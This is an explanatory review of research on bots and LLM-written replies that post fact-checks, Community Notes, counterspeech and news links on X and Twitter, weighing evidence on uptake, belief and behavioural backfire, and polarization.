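# What happens when bots and AI agents add fact-checks, summaries and context notes to online debates

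## What these bots do and how their effects are measured

Software now posts reference material in discussions on X, Reddit and Wikipedia and in private group chats. "Reference material" here means fact-checks, links to sources, summaries and short notes with missing context. A bot is a software-run account that posts or edits without a person approving each message. Many newer bots rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. Researchers want to know whether people use the material, whether it backfires, and whether it pushes political camps apart or brings them closer.

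One exchange went roughly like this. A Twitter user shared an article claiming that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had once evicted a disabled combat veteran for owning a therapy dog. A stranger replied, politely, that the article might not be true, and added: "I found a link on Snopes that says this headline is false." Snopes is a fact-checking website, and the reply linked to the correct information. The stranger was a bot. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, used a set of such accounts to answer 2,000 people who had shared false political news on Twitter, the platform that is now X. The wording and the claim come from the account of the experiment in MIT News, *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*

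### Four features that separate the cases

A bot's message is an unsolicited reply if nobody asked for it, and a summoned answer if a user tagged or called the bot, as people on X do with the chatbot Grok. People who call a bot have already decided that they want to hear from it, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people react to a correction they didn't ask for.

Cases also differ in who approves the message. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers chose the wording and the bots sent it. In Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write and rate short context notes on posts, an automated account may propose a note, but the public sees it only after volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This requirement screens out some notes and delays the others.

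Bots also differ in whether they are labeled as bots. The Twitter bots looked like people, and each had existed for at least three months and had at least 1,000 followers. Labeling a bot honestly doesn't necessarily weaken its corrections. In a survey experiment with 1,576 parents, Burston, Sun and colleagues found that a bot's correction of a false claim about human papillomavirus vaccines left parents with more accurate beliefs than a control group that had not seen the claim, while an ordinary user's correction did not. The experiment tested only one claim and one simple correction, and most threads are more complicated.

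The last feature is the audience. A reply addresses the person who shared the claim, even if others can read it, and it works if that person reconsiders. A context note under a post addresses every reader, so it can work by stopping them from sharing the post, even if its author ignores the note.

### Uptake, backfire and polarization

Uptake covers whether people see, answer, approve, follow or believe the added material. One measure is the share of proposed Community Notes that get enough approval to appear in public. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, put it at 10.1 percent for notes on English-language posts between October 2022 and June 2024. One form of uptake doesn't guarantee another, since many people read a note without believing any of it.

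Belief backfire happens when a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. To test for it, a researcher can show the correction to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then ask everyone how far they agree with the claim. Higher agreement among those who saw the correction is evidence of backfire.

Behavioural backfire happens when people behave worse after a correction, whatever they believe. According to MIT News, the accuracy of the news sources that corrected users retweeted fell by roughly 1 percent in the 24 hours after the Twitter bots replied.

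Polarization is a growing distance between political camps in their opinions, their feelings about each other, or the sources they trust. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, cites a March 2018 poll in which 82 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans agreed that Russia had created and spread fake news stories to help Trump win in 2016, a gap of 53 points. Surveys can track whether this gap grows. It can grow even when a fact-check doesn't backfire. If the fact-check persuades another ten percent of Democrats and no Republicans, the camps move further apart although nobody's beliefs have become less accurate.

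Some researchers also describe a backfire of reach, in which a correction helps the false claim spread. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a study of Japanese vaccine rumours on X, distinguishes this from belief backfire because opponents may quote and share a correction with hostile intent whether or not it has changed anyone's mind.

### What each kind of study can answer

In a survey experiment, researchers show posts to recruited participants, add a correction for a randomly chosen group, and ask participants what they believe. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, did this with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants rated the accuracy of real Facebook posts about COVID-19 from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate). Corrections lowered belief in the false posts by 0.01 to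 0.16 points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a link to a news organisation's fact-check, with a visible headline preview, had no clear extra benefit.

Such a study can show how a correction affects belief when people look at it, but it provides much weaker evidence of what they do afterwards. Altay and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to rate a post's accuracy makes them think about accuracy, which few people do while scrolling, and that saying one would share a post is different from sharing it. Their participants also could not click the links.

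A field experiment is a randomized test on real users in their usual setting. Because users are randomly assigned to get the message or not, the groups are alike on average beforehand, and a later difference between them can be attributed to the message. However, researchers usually see only behaviour. Mosleh and colleagues could record what people retweeted, but not whether anyone still believed the story about the therapy dog.

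Total spread is also hard to measure in field experiments. In a test run by X, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misleading posts than users who did not. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* why that figure cannot simply be converted into a drop in reach. When a user who sees the note declines to repost, followers in the other group never receive the post either, so the notes affect both groups. Small changes in each person's choice to share can also add up to large or negligible changes in how many people a post reaches.

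To measure total spread, researchers use observational data, which are records of what happened on the platform without random assignment. These data cover tens of thousands of real posts, but the posts with corrections may differ in other ways from the posts without them.

### Why corrected posts can look more viral

A hypothetical example shows how misleading it can be to compare corrected posts with uncorrected ones. Suppose that every uncorrected post gains half as many reposts after its sixth hour as before it, and that a correction halves this later growth. Post A is popular, so people notice it and correct it at hour six. Post B is obscure, and nobody corrects it.

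| | Reposts in first six hours | Reposts afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (correction at hour six) | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Post B (no correction) | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The correction reduced post A's reposts by 250, but the post still has more than eight times as many as the uncorrected one. Someone who compares only the totals may wrongly conclude that the correction helped spread the falsehood. This is a selection problem, since post A attracted the correction because it was already going viral.

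Looking only at post A leads to the opposite mistake, overstating the correction's effect. Its reposts fell from 1,000 to 250, but they would have fallen to 500 anyway as the post aged. The solution is to compare the two slowdowns. Post A's later reposts were 25 percent of its earlier ones and post B's were 50 percent, so the correction halved post A's later reposts. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences design, and it assumes that both posts would have slowed at the same rate without the correction.

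The pattern in real data is much the same as in the example. In the Community Notes records that Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues collected, posts with a displayed note had a median of 432 reposts in their first 36 hours, against 258 for posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The team paired each post that displayed a note with a similar one that did not, matching on factors such as the author's followers and the topic, and gave the second post an imaginary display time. In that comparison, notes reduced later reposts by 62.0 percent.

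Slaughter and colleagues used a different method, synthetic control. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that didn't, choosing the weights so that the average had the same history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour. They estimated that notes reduced reposts by 46.1 percent after they appeared, but by only 11.6 percent over a post's whole life, because most of the reposting had happened before the note arrived. Both figures are needed to understand what notes achieve.

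Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If a newspaper debunks a claim in a post, its article might prompt volunteers to approve a note and also discourage people from sharing the post. The note's estimated effect would then include some of the article's effect.

### How belief backfire became famous, and what happened next

The idea became famous through Nyhan and Reifler (2010), *When Corrections Fail*. The two political scientists reasoned that people argue in their heads against unwelcome information, and that someone who argues hard enough may end up with more reasons for the old belief than before. In the autumn of 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article quoting President Bush on the danger that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. One version also reported the official finding that Iraq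 had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

The analysis rested on this equation:

agreement = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × correction × ideology + β₄ × knowledge

Here correction is 1 for students who read the corrected version and 0 for the others, ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative), and knowledge is a score on a short political quiz. The effect of the correction on a student is therefore β₁ + β₃ × ideology. A negative value means the correction worked, and a positive value indicates belief backfire.

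Among conservative students, agreement was 32 percent without the correction and 64 percent with it, while among everyone else it was 22 percent without it and 13 percent with it. The gap between the two groups was therefore 10 points without the correction and 51 points with it. But the study included only 33 conservatives across both versions of the article, so a handful of different answers would have erased the effect.

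The next spring Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version of the Iraq test with a new group of students, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They suggested that Republican leaders might have moved away from that argument for the war, that the issue might have mattered less by then, or that the new wording might have changed the result. Corrections backfired in two of the five experiments they ran in 2005 and 2006. Journalists and other researchers nonetheless took the paper to show that corrections generally make things worse, and Nyhan later wrote an article rejecting that reading.

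*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016; published in a journal in 2019) tested for the effect on a larger scale, with more than 10,100 people in five experiments on 52 issues. Wood and Porter chose polarized issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction triggered it. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them for a further study, on a claim by Trump about crime, and found that the correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

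By 2021 Nyhan was calling backfire "extremely rare in practice". He thought the main problems were reaching people and how quickly corrections wear off. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Porter and Wood (2024), in *Factual corrections*, agree that backfire is exceptionally uncommon and suspect that research design may produce the cases that do appear. They find that corrections temporarily improve factual accuracy across many countries and political groups but mostly don't change attitudes.

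A much-cited 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to show otherwise. It reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science had no significant success on average (0.11 standard deviations). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed how far a correction lowers a false belief with how much of the belief survives it, counting the second as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When he separated the two quantities, corrections lowered false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 of the misinformation's influence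 persisted.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling, partly because only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both quantities. But they estimate the effect of corrections at 0.39 and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. So the dispute is about how to summarize a partial success, and neither side claims that corrections backfire.

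According to *Angry but Accurate* (2026), a study of Twitter users who push back against misinformation, the backfire effects feared early on have largely failed to replicate on average. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis in which debunking modestly weakened even conspiracy beliefs, mainly through direct fact-checking and alternative explanations. A bot's one-line reply with a link usually offers no alternative explanation.

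There is better evidence for two other dangers than for belief backfire. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, cites evidence that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. Behavioural backfire may also still occur in some people. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 X accounts for four weeks before and after a note was displayed, or, in the comparison group, before and after an imaginary note. They found no overall change in how many posts, or how many misleading posts, the accounts published. However, the quarter of accounts with the most misleading record beforehand published 10.2 percent more posts after their first correction. The notes were not randomly assigned,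 so something else that happened to those accounts at about the same time could explain the rise.

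## Twitter bots that replied to false news with fact-check links

The best-known evidence of behavioural backfire comes from twelve Twitter accounts that researchers at MIT and the University of Exeter ran in early 2020, including the one that replied about Trump and the therapy dog. Six accounts had a Democratic identity and six a Republican one, shown in the profile name and bio. The accounts were otherwise identical except for their names. All of them looked like white men because most of the people they would write to were white men.

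In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) made their bot accounts look real. They bought each one 1,000 followers and had it follow politicians and mainstream news outlets on its own political side and retweet about 50 of their recent tweets. After every correction, the bot retweeted something else so that a user who opened its profile would be less likely to notice a string of similar fact-checks.

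Several publications came out of a single deployment of these accounts, so any weakness in it affects all their results. In 2021 Mosleh and colleagues analysed what users retweeted after a correction. Martel and colleagues analysed whether users answered it, and they describe the 2021 paper as a follow-up analysis of the same data. An early version of their findings appeared on a conference poster by Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2020), *Social corrections across party lines in a Twitter field experiment*. The publications also give matching figures of 2,000 users selected and 1,586 replies sent, with 1,454 delivered by the 2021 count and 1,456 by the 2025 count.

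To find people to correct, the team looked for tweets posted between 11 November 2019 and 3 January 2020 that linked to any of 11 political articles Snopes had rated false. One article claimed that Ukraine had given the Clinton Foundation more money than any other country had. The team left out users with more than 10,000 followers. It also left out users who followed no political accounts, because it estimated people's politics from the accounts they followed. It then picked 2,000 users, balancing the politics of the stories as far as possible, but 75.4 percent of the users were still conservative. Some people share a false story to mock it, so the team paid raters to read the tweets. According to 1Cademy (2021), a collection of student notes on research papers, the raters concluded that most users had shared the stories without criticism.

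### A random day for each user

The team randomized the day on which each user would get a reply, instead of correcting half the users and leaving the other half alone. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. The researchers first grouped users with similar follower counts, recent activity and politics into blocks, then spread the blocks at random over the days of the experiment. From 30 January to 12 February 2020, according to 1Cademy, the bots sent about 114 replies a day, all within a single hour.

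Users served as the comparison group until the day the bots replied to them. On the sixth day, for example, the bots replied to about 114 people while some 1,300 were still waiting, so the team could compare what the two groups shared over the next 24 hours. If a scandal that day led everyone to share worse articles, the difference between the groups would still reflect the bots' replies.

People vary a lot in what they normally share, so Mosleh and colleagues scored each user against his or her own past:

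relative score = the day's score − the user's average score before the correction

Suppose a user's retweets usually come from sources rated 60 out of 100, and the average falls to 58 on the day after the reply, giving a relative score of −2. If users who have not yet received a reply average −0.5 on the same day, the estimated effect of the reply is −1.5. Users who shared nothing that could be scored on a given day got a zero, meaning no change. This was the cautious choice because zeros pull the estimate towards no effect.

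Twitter suspended the accounts after two weeks, and 414 users never got a reply. Chance had decided who would come last, so the suspension made the study smaller but shouldn't have biased it. Another 132 replies failed to arrive, for instance because the recipient had a protected account. Mosleh and colleagues still counted those 132 users as corrected. People whom a reply can't reach may differ from everyone else, so dropping them from the corrected group alone would have undone the randomization. The average therefore includes some people who never saw a correction. If the reply affected only those who received it, its effect on them was about a tenth larger than the estimates.

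The replies came around 81 days after the original tweets, when the stories had already done most of their spreading, so the experiment can't show whether a prompt reply would have limited a story's spread. People may also find a stranger who brings up an article months later odder or more intrusive than one who replies within minutes, but nobody knows whether that made the reaction worse.

### What users retweeted afterwards

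Mosleh and colleagues estimated that the accuracy of the news sources users retweeted fell by 1 to 1.4 percent in the 24 hours after a reply. According to MIT News, this analysis covered over 7,000 political retweets with links, and the partisan slant of the retweeted content rose by a little more than 1 percent and the toxicity of its language by about 3 percent. Tweets that the users wrote themselves did not get detectably worse on any of these measures.

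These changes are small, but press coverage made them sound larger. MIT News announced that people post "even more misinformation" after a correction, but the researchers rated the outlets that users linked to, and unreliable outlets also publish true articles. Vice's *Confronting Disinformation Spreaders on Twitter Only Makes It Worse, MIT Scientists Say* concluded that it is bad to correct falsehoods at all. In the same article, David Rand, one of the researchers, said only that a correction "slightly decreased the quality" of later retweets. The reported effects also cover a single day, so they don't show whether users went back to normal the next day.

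The result is evidence of behavioural backfire but not of belief backfire, because the team never asked users what they believed. It scored their subsequent retweets, whatever the topic. A woman who reads the Snopes article, accepts that Trump never evicted the veteran and then retweets an angry piece from a partisan site would count towards the decline, even though the correction had worked. Martel and colleagues similarly suggest that the harm may be specific to sharing that people do with little attention, and may not extend to what they believe.

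The rise in slant is the only result that bears on polarization. It means that corrected users passed on somewhat more one-sided material for a day. The experiment didn't measure whether they or their followers became more hostile to the other party.

### Does embarrassment explain it?

Rand suggested that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to social matters such as embarrassment. By his account, this distraction should show up mainly in retweets, because people spend a relatively long time writing a tweet and very little deciding whether to retweet.

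The team had some reason to expect corrections to improve sharing. In an earlier study in *Nature*, Rand and other colleagues found that asking people to judge the accuracy of one random headline improved the quality of the news they shared afterwards. Rand told Vice that a direct correction might have been an even stronger reminder. Later work supports the view that attention to accuracy affects sharing on Twitter. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues showed Twitter users three ads a day that prompted them to think about accuracy. Among active users who had shared misinformation before, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. Private reminders and public corrections both draw attention to accuracy, but sharing improved after the reminders and worsened after the corrections, so it is reasonable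 to suspect that being corrected in public caused the decline.

The effects were slightly larger when the bot belonged to the user's own party. This also counts against the idea that users retweeted worse material out of anger at the other side, since bots from the opposite party should then have had the larger effect. Being corrected by one's own side may well be more embarrassing, but this is a guess made after seeing the result.

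The experiment can't show whether the correction or the sudden attention of a stranger made users' retweets worse, because it compared users who had received a correction with users who had received nothing. A third group that received a neutral reply, such as "interesting article, thanks", would have helped separate the two. Martel and colleagues did include a neutral message in a later survey, which asked 1,606 people to imagine getting either a correction or a friendly reply with a link to another story. Participants who imagined a correction didn't feel more obliged to answer, but they believed more strongly that other Twitter users would expect them to, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. That is some evidence that a correction makes people think about their audience, but the situation was imagined and the survey didn't involve retweets.

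The bots themselves are another possible cause. Before the correction, bots had followed half of the users and liked their tweets. Some of these users followed the bot back, more often when it was from their own party. They would then have had a partisan account's retweets in their feeds, which could have made what they shared more slanted even if the correction didn't embarrass them, especially if the bot was from their own party. Mosleh and colleagues included earlier contact in some of their models, which helps, but a design without the partisan accounts would have been cleaner.

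Even the contrast between retweets and original tweets supports the explanation less than it seems to. Detecting an effect on retweets but not on original tweets doesn't prove that the two effects differ. If users wrote fewer scorable tweets of their own, an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect in those tweets. Vice described the explanation as the team's best guess, which is still fair.

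The embarrassment explanation also depends on users taking the bots for people. A labeled bot might embarrass its target less, since no person appears to be judging them, or it might annoy them more. The researchers hid the automation to study how users correct each other, and MIT's ethics committee allowed the study to proceed without users' consent. The researchers didn't tell users afterwards either, because the bots couldn't send private messages to people who didn't follow them, and the team thought a public notice linking someone to an experiment on false news would be a worse violation of privacy.

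### Who answered the bots

Martel and colleagues studied what makes people respond to corrections. They cite an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73 percent of the corrections they got from other users. Their own experiment randomly varied whether the bot shared the user's party and whether it had followed the user and liked three of their tweets a day before the correction. The bots' replies came in 12 versions, all polite. Politeness probably made little difference, since Martel, Mosleh and Rand found little evidence elsewhere that the strength or depth of a correction affects whether people reply to it or accept it.

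Contact in advance had a side effect that nobody had planned for:

| Bot's party | Earlier contact | Replies delivered | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as user's | No | 381 | 3.8% |
| Opposite | No | 382 | 4.5% |
| Same as user's | Yes | 364 | 6.4% |
| Opposite | Yes | 329 | 18.0% |

Many users apparently blocked a bot from the other party as soon as it followed them. These users were presumably among the most hostile to the other side, so the 329 who remained were less hostile as a group than the users in the other three conditions, which makes the comparison unreliable.

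To deal with this, the researchers first ran the analysis without the affected condition, then ran it again with that condition included and the other three reweighted. They trained a classifier on user characteristics, such as party, follower count and number of tweets, to predict whether each user would have received a reply from an opposite-party bot that had followed them first. Users who would probably have blocked such a bot counted for less, which made all four groups resemble the 329. This reweighting works only if the recorded characteristics capture what leads people to block.

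Engagement meant replying to the correction, liking it, retweeting it, or deleting the tweet with the false story. The paper's standard errors depend on group size and on how often each outcome occurred, so they allow a rough estimate of how common engagement was. By this estimate, about a quarter of users without earlier contact engaged. About one in nine users in this group engaged positively, which includes deleting the tweet, and about as many resisted the correction.

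Among users who shared the bot's party, earlier contact raised engagement by 6.6 percentage points. Negative engagement rose by 5.2 points and positive engagement by 1.4. Only the negative increase was distinguishable from chance, but the difference between the two increases was not. In the analysis with all four conditions and the reweighting, the effect of contact was 5.3 points. Among users without earlier contact, sharing the bot's party made almost no difference (0.3 points).

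So following users and liking three of their tweets got the researchers more replies, many of which were probably arguments. Martel and colleagues see value even in hostile replies, because they show how people respond to a correction and may start a conversation that eventually changes someone's mind. But their bots didn't continue the conversation, and the researchers themselves say that engagement is no proxy for a correction's success. These figures therefore don't show whether a bot meant to lower belief in false stories should follow people first.

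In an exploratory analysis of the 355 users with the strongest partisan leanings, contact seemed to help if the bot was on their side and to hurt if it was on the other side. Less partisan users responded more after contact in general. The same pattern appeared in the team's first survey. In both cases the researchers looked for it after the main analysis, so it needs a new test.

That first survey asked 808 American online workers with Twitter accounts to imagine getting a correction, with or without the earlier follow and likes. Contact raised the share who said they would reply by 8.3 percentage points, and by 9.8 points in a repeat with 948 people. Shared party had no clear effect in either survey alone, but pooling the two gave an effect of 5.1 points, so party may have a modest effect that the field experiment was too small to detect. Contact apparently works because people feel they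 owe an answer to someone who has shown an interest in them. In the later survey of 1,606 people, a follow and a few likes increased how obliged participants felt to answer by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whether the message was a correction or a friendly remark.

### Later evidence on corrected users

Repeating the experiment on X is harder now because the team collected its data through an academic access programme that no longer exists. The closest later test is a 2026 study of corrected X accounts by Chuai and colleagues, including Mosleh. It estimated that overall posting changed by −0.1 percent after an account's first Community Note, though the data are compatible with changes from −2.7 to +2.6 percent.

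This doesn't contradict the Twitter experiment. Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, not replies or reposts, and users' own tweets hadn't deteriorated in the 2020 experiment either. The retweet effect, which made the 2021 paper famous, hasn't been tested directly for Community Notes. Unlike a reply, a Community Note also doesn't come from a single person confronting the author. If embarrassment in front of a particular stranger drives the effect, notes might not produce it.

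The accounts with the most misleading record posted more, and there is suggestive evidence that their misleading posts rose by 8.3 percent. Original posts take some effort, so careless retweeting doesn't explain this increase well. If the notes caused it, it looks more like defiance.

### Replies written by a language model

The MIT bots sent a few stock sentences. An LLM can tailor its reply to each post, which might work better. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on hate speech in a field experiment with 2,664 X users who had posted something hateful in June or July 2024. Counterspeech is a reply that asks the author of a hateful post to reconsider. It usually contains no fact-check, so the experiment is relevant here for its unsolicited, tailored replies, but we can learn little from it about the effect of presenting evidence.

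The researchers searched X for hateful terms, checked the posts by hand and randomly assigned each user who had written one to one of five conditions. One group got no reply. Two groups got a message appealing to empathy with the people under attack, either a stock message or one that Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, had written for that post. The other two got a warning about the consequences of such posts for their personal and professional lives, again either stock or tailored. The tailored replies were two or three short sentences long. People controlled the accounts and checked the tone of the replies, so these were not bots in the strict sense.

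For two weeks afterwards the researchers recorded whether users deleted the post, how many hateful posts they published and how the toxicity of their language changed:

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Empathy, stock | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Empathy, tailored | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Warning, stock | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
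| Warning, tailored | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the stock warning clearly helped, cutting hateful posts by about one per user compared with no reply. Users who got a tailored appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who got no reply, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The stock appeal to empathy did about as badly.

Tailored replies did worse than stock replies in five of six comparisons, which covered two kinds of message and three outcomes, and two of the differences were statistically significant. Tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than stock warnings, and tailored empathetic messages led to a toxicity increase 2.8 points larger than stock ones did.

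Both findings are weak. Their p-values are 0.032 and 0.048, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The difference between the two warnings also lost significance (p = 0.107) when the researchers allowed for paying subscribers reacting differently. Adjustment shrinks the gap in toxicity between the two empathy groups from nearly 7 points to 2.8, which suggests that a lot of noise remains even in a sample of this size. There is therefore only weak evidence that tailored replies are worse, but there is none that they are better, which may matter more to anyone thinking of paying for an LLM to write them.

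Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognized the tailored messages as machine-written and felt deceived or resisted them. They recorded only what people posted, so they could not test this explanation. They also point out that the studies in which an LLM changed people's minds mostly involved long conversations, whereas their users got one short message from a stranger. Unlike the MIT team, they told users about the experiment at the end and let them withdraw, and 15 withdrew.

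Other studies of counterspeech have been more encouraging. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets and found that perspective-taking replies reduced hate speech and its amplification. Bär and colleagues, who based their stock messages on earlier successful work, think X may have become more hostile, with fewer repercussions for what people post.

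The method of tailoring may also matter. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments from political communities on Reddit, varying the model's training and the information it had about the conversation and the user. Paid raters found the replies more persuasive when the model was simply given the preceding messages and some of the user's earlier comments. Replies from several more elaborate methods were worse than generic ones. However, none of the raters had just had a comment of their own criticized in public.

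## Twitter bots that carried news links and opposing views

Two experiments on Twitter tested bots that added to what people read, rather than correcting something false they had shared. In one, researchers paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a bot that retweeted the other side. In the other, bots sent links to balanced news outlets to people who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle.

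### A month of the other side's tweets

In October 2017 a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) asked them how far they agreed with ten policy statements and turned the answers into a score on a seven-point scale, with higher scores for more conservative opinions.

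A week later the researchers offered a random part of the sample $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month. Participants knew that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Republicans got a liberal bot and Democrats a conservative one. The bots drew their retweets at random from a list of 4,176 political accounts of elected officials, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups.

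People can follow an account without reading it, so the researchers paid participants up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the tweets. The bot also posted an animal picture twice a day. The researchers deleted the pictures just before each quiz and asked participants to name the animal. Of the people who got the offer, 64.9 percent of Democrats and 57.2 percent of Republicans accepted it. About 62 percent of those who followed a bot could answer all the questions about a week's tweets, and half could identify the animal.

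Bail and colleagues then repeated the opinion survey and analysed 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans. Republicans who had received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who had not, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.03 to 0.21, calculated from the published test statistics. Democrats who had received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal than those who had not, with an interval from 0.07 points more liberal to 0.03 points more conservative. The typical Republican shift was about the same as moving one of the survey's ten answers by one step, which changes the average by 0.1.

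The paper also gives larger estimates for people who paid more attention (positive numbers mean more conservative):

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got the offer | +0.12 (316 people) | −0.02 (416 people) |
| Followed the bot all month | +0.19 (181) | −0.04 (271) |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | +0.31 (121) | −0.05 (211) |
| Answered all of them correctly | +0.60 (53) | −0.14 (66) |

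The closest readers appear to have reacted most strongly largely because of the method. Each estimate takes the average shift among everyone who got the offer and attributes it to the people in that row, assuming that the bot had no effect on anybody else. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans are 38 percent, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 gives the 0.31 in the table. The estimates would therefore rise from row to row even if attention made no difference. The 0.60 also assumes that the tweets had no effect on 121 people who could answer questions about them, which is hard to believe. The first two rows are the safest to rely on.

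### Why only the Republican shift was clear

The study had more Democrats than Republicans and measured Democrats' shift more precisely, so a shortage of Democrats doesn't explain the result. Democrats' estimated shift was about a sixth as large as Republicans'. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference between the two shifts at 0.10 points, with an interval from about zero to 0.20. So the evidence that Republicans moved away from the liberal bot is fairly good, but the evidence that they did so more than Democrats moved away from the conservative one is borderline.

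Before collecting any data, Bail and colleagues predicted that conservatives would react more strongly than liberals. They drew on research suggesting that conservatives care more about certainty and tradition, while liberals care more about change and diversity. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the researchers say they could not identify the mechanism. Their extra analyses made them confident that the stronger reaction did not come from differences in how extreme the two bots' messages were, or in how old and young people use social media.

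The study could not rule out several other explanations. Participants saw more political content overall, and no group followed a bot that retweeted its own side, so the extra politics alone may have hardened Republicans' opinions. The liberal bot may also have shown Republicans more messages from women and from members of racial and ethnic minorities, and some may have reacted to the people rather than the arguments. The messages came from prominent figures, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. Someone who dislikes politicians might have reacted less badly to a liberal neighbour.

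Who delivers opposing views may matter a good deal. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with a two-month Facebook experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, in which the opposing views came from news outlets and hostility between the parties fell. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall at 0.96 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party. Both findings can be true, because Bail's team measured opinions about policy and Levy measured feelings about people. A Republican might come to dislike Democrats a little less while growing surer that they are wrong about taxes.

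In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of research on how opinions change, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this kind of backfire "far from universal". They compare Bail's experiment with one on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in which showing people less content from like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarized. Meta was taking special measures against misinformation at the time, so the result might differ in a more ordinary period.

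### Links for people who post about sport

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, argue that getting too little political news of any kind is a bigger problem for most people than getting bad political news. They therefore looked for users who were discussing other topics. Using a list of 1,763 keywords, such as the names of athletes, films and brands, they found 28,457 active users in the United States and randomly assigned them to receive replies from bots with male names and photos, replies from bots with female names and photos, or no replies.

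The 28 bots ran from 19 January to 3 February 2023. Every eight hours the software collected users' recent tweets, and a bot replied to those that matched a keyword, at most once a day per user. Each reply began with a remark generated by GPT-2, an early LLM that Microsoft had adapted for conversation by training it on Reddit comments. For example, it might answer a tweet about a baseball pitcher with "He's the best player in the league." The reply then linked to the sport, entertainment or lifestyle section of an outlet such as the *Wall Street Journal* and invited the user to follow that outlet's account. The team chose outlets that the ratings company Ad Fontes scored as reliable and not strongly partisan. The bots looked like people, but their profiles stated that researchers at the University of California, Davis, ran them.

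The bots sent 28,211 replies, none of them to the control group. Of the 28,457 users, 6,477 didn't tweet during the experiment and another 3,674 didn't use a keyword, so the bots had nothing to reply to. If the three groups were about the same size, the users the bots reached got an average of just over two replies in two weeks.

Among those users, the ones who heard from a female bot followed 0.75 more news accounts than the control group, and those who heard from a male bot followed 0.69 more. Users followed 14 news accounts on average before the experiment, so these are increases of about 5 percent. Female bots also led users to like slightly more news posts (0.04 standard deviations). Neither kind of bot had a detectable effect on how much news users shared, how often they posted about politics or how many political posts they liked.

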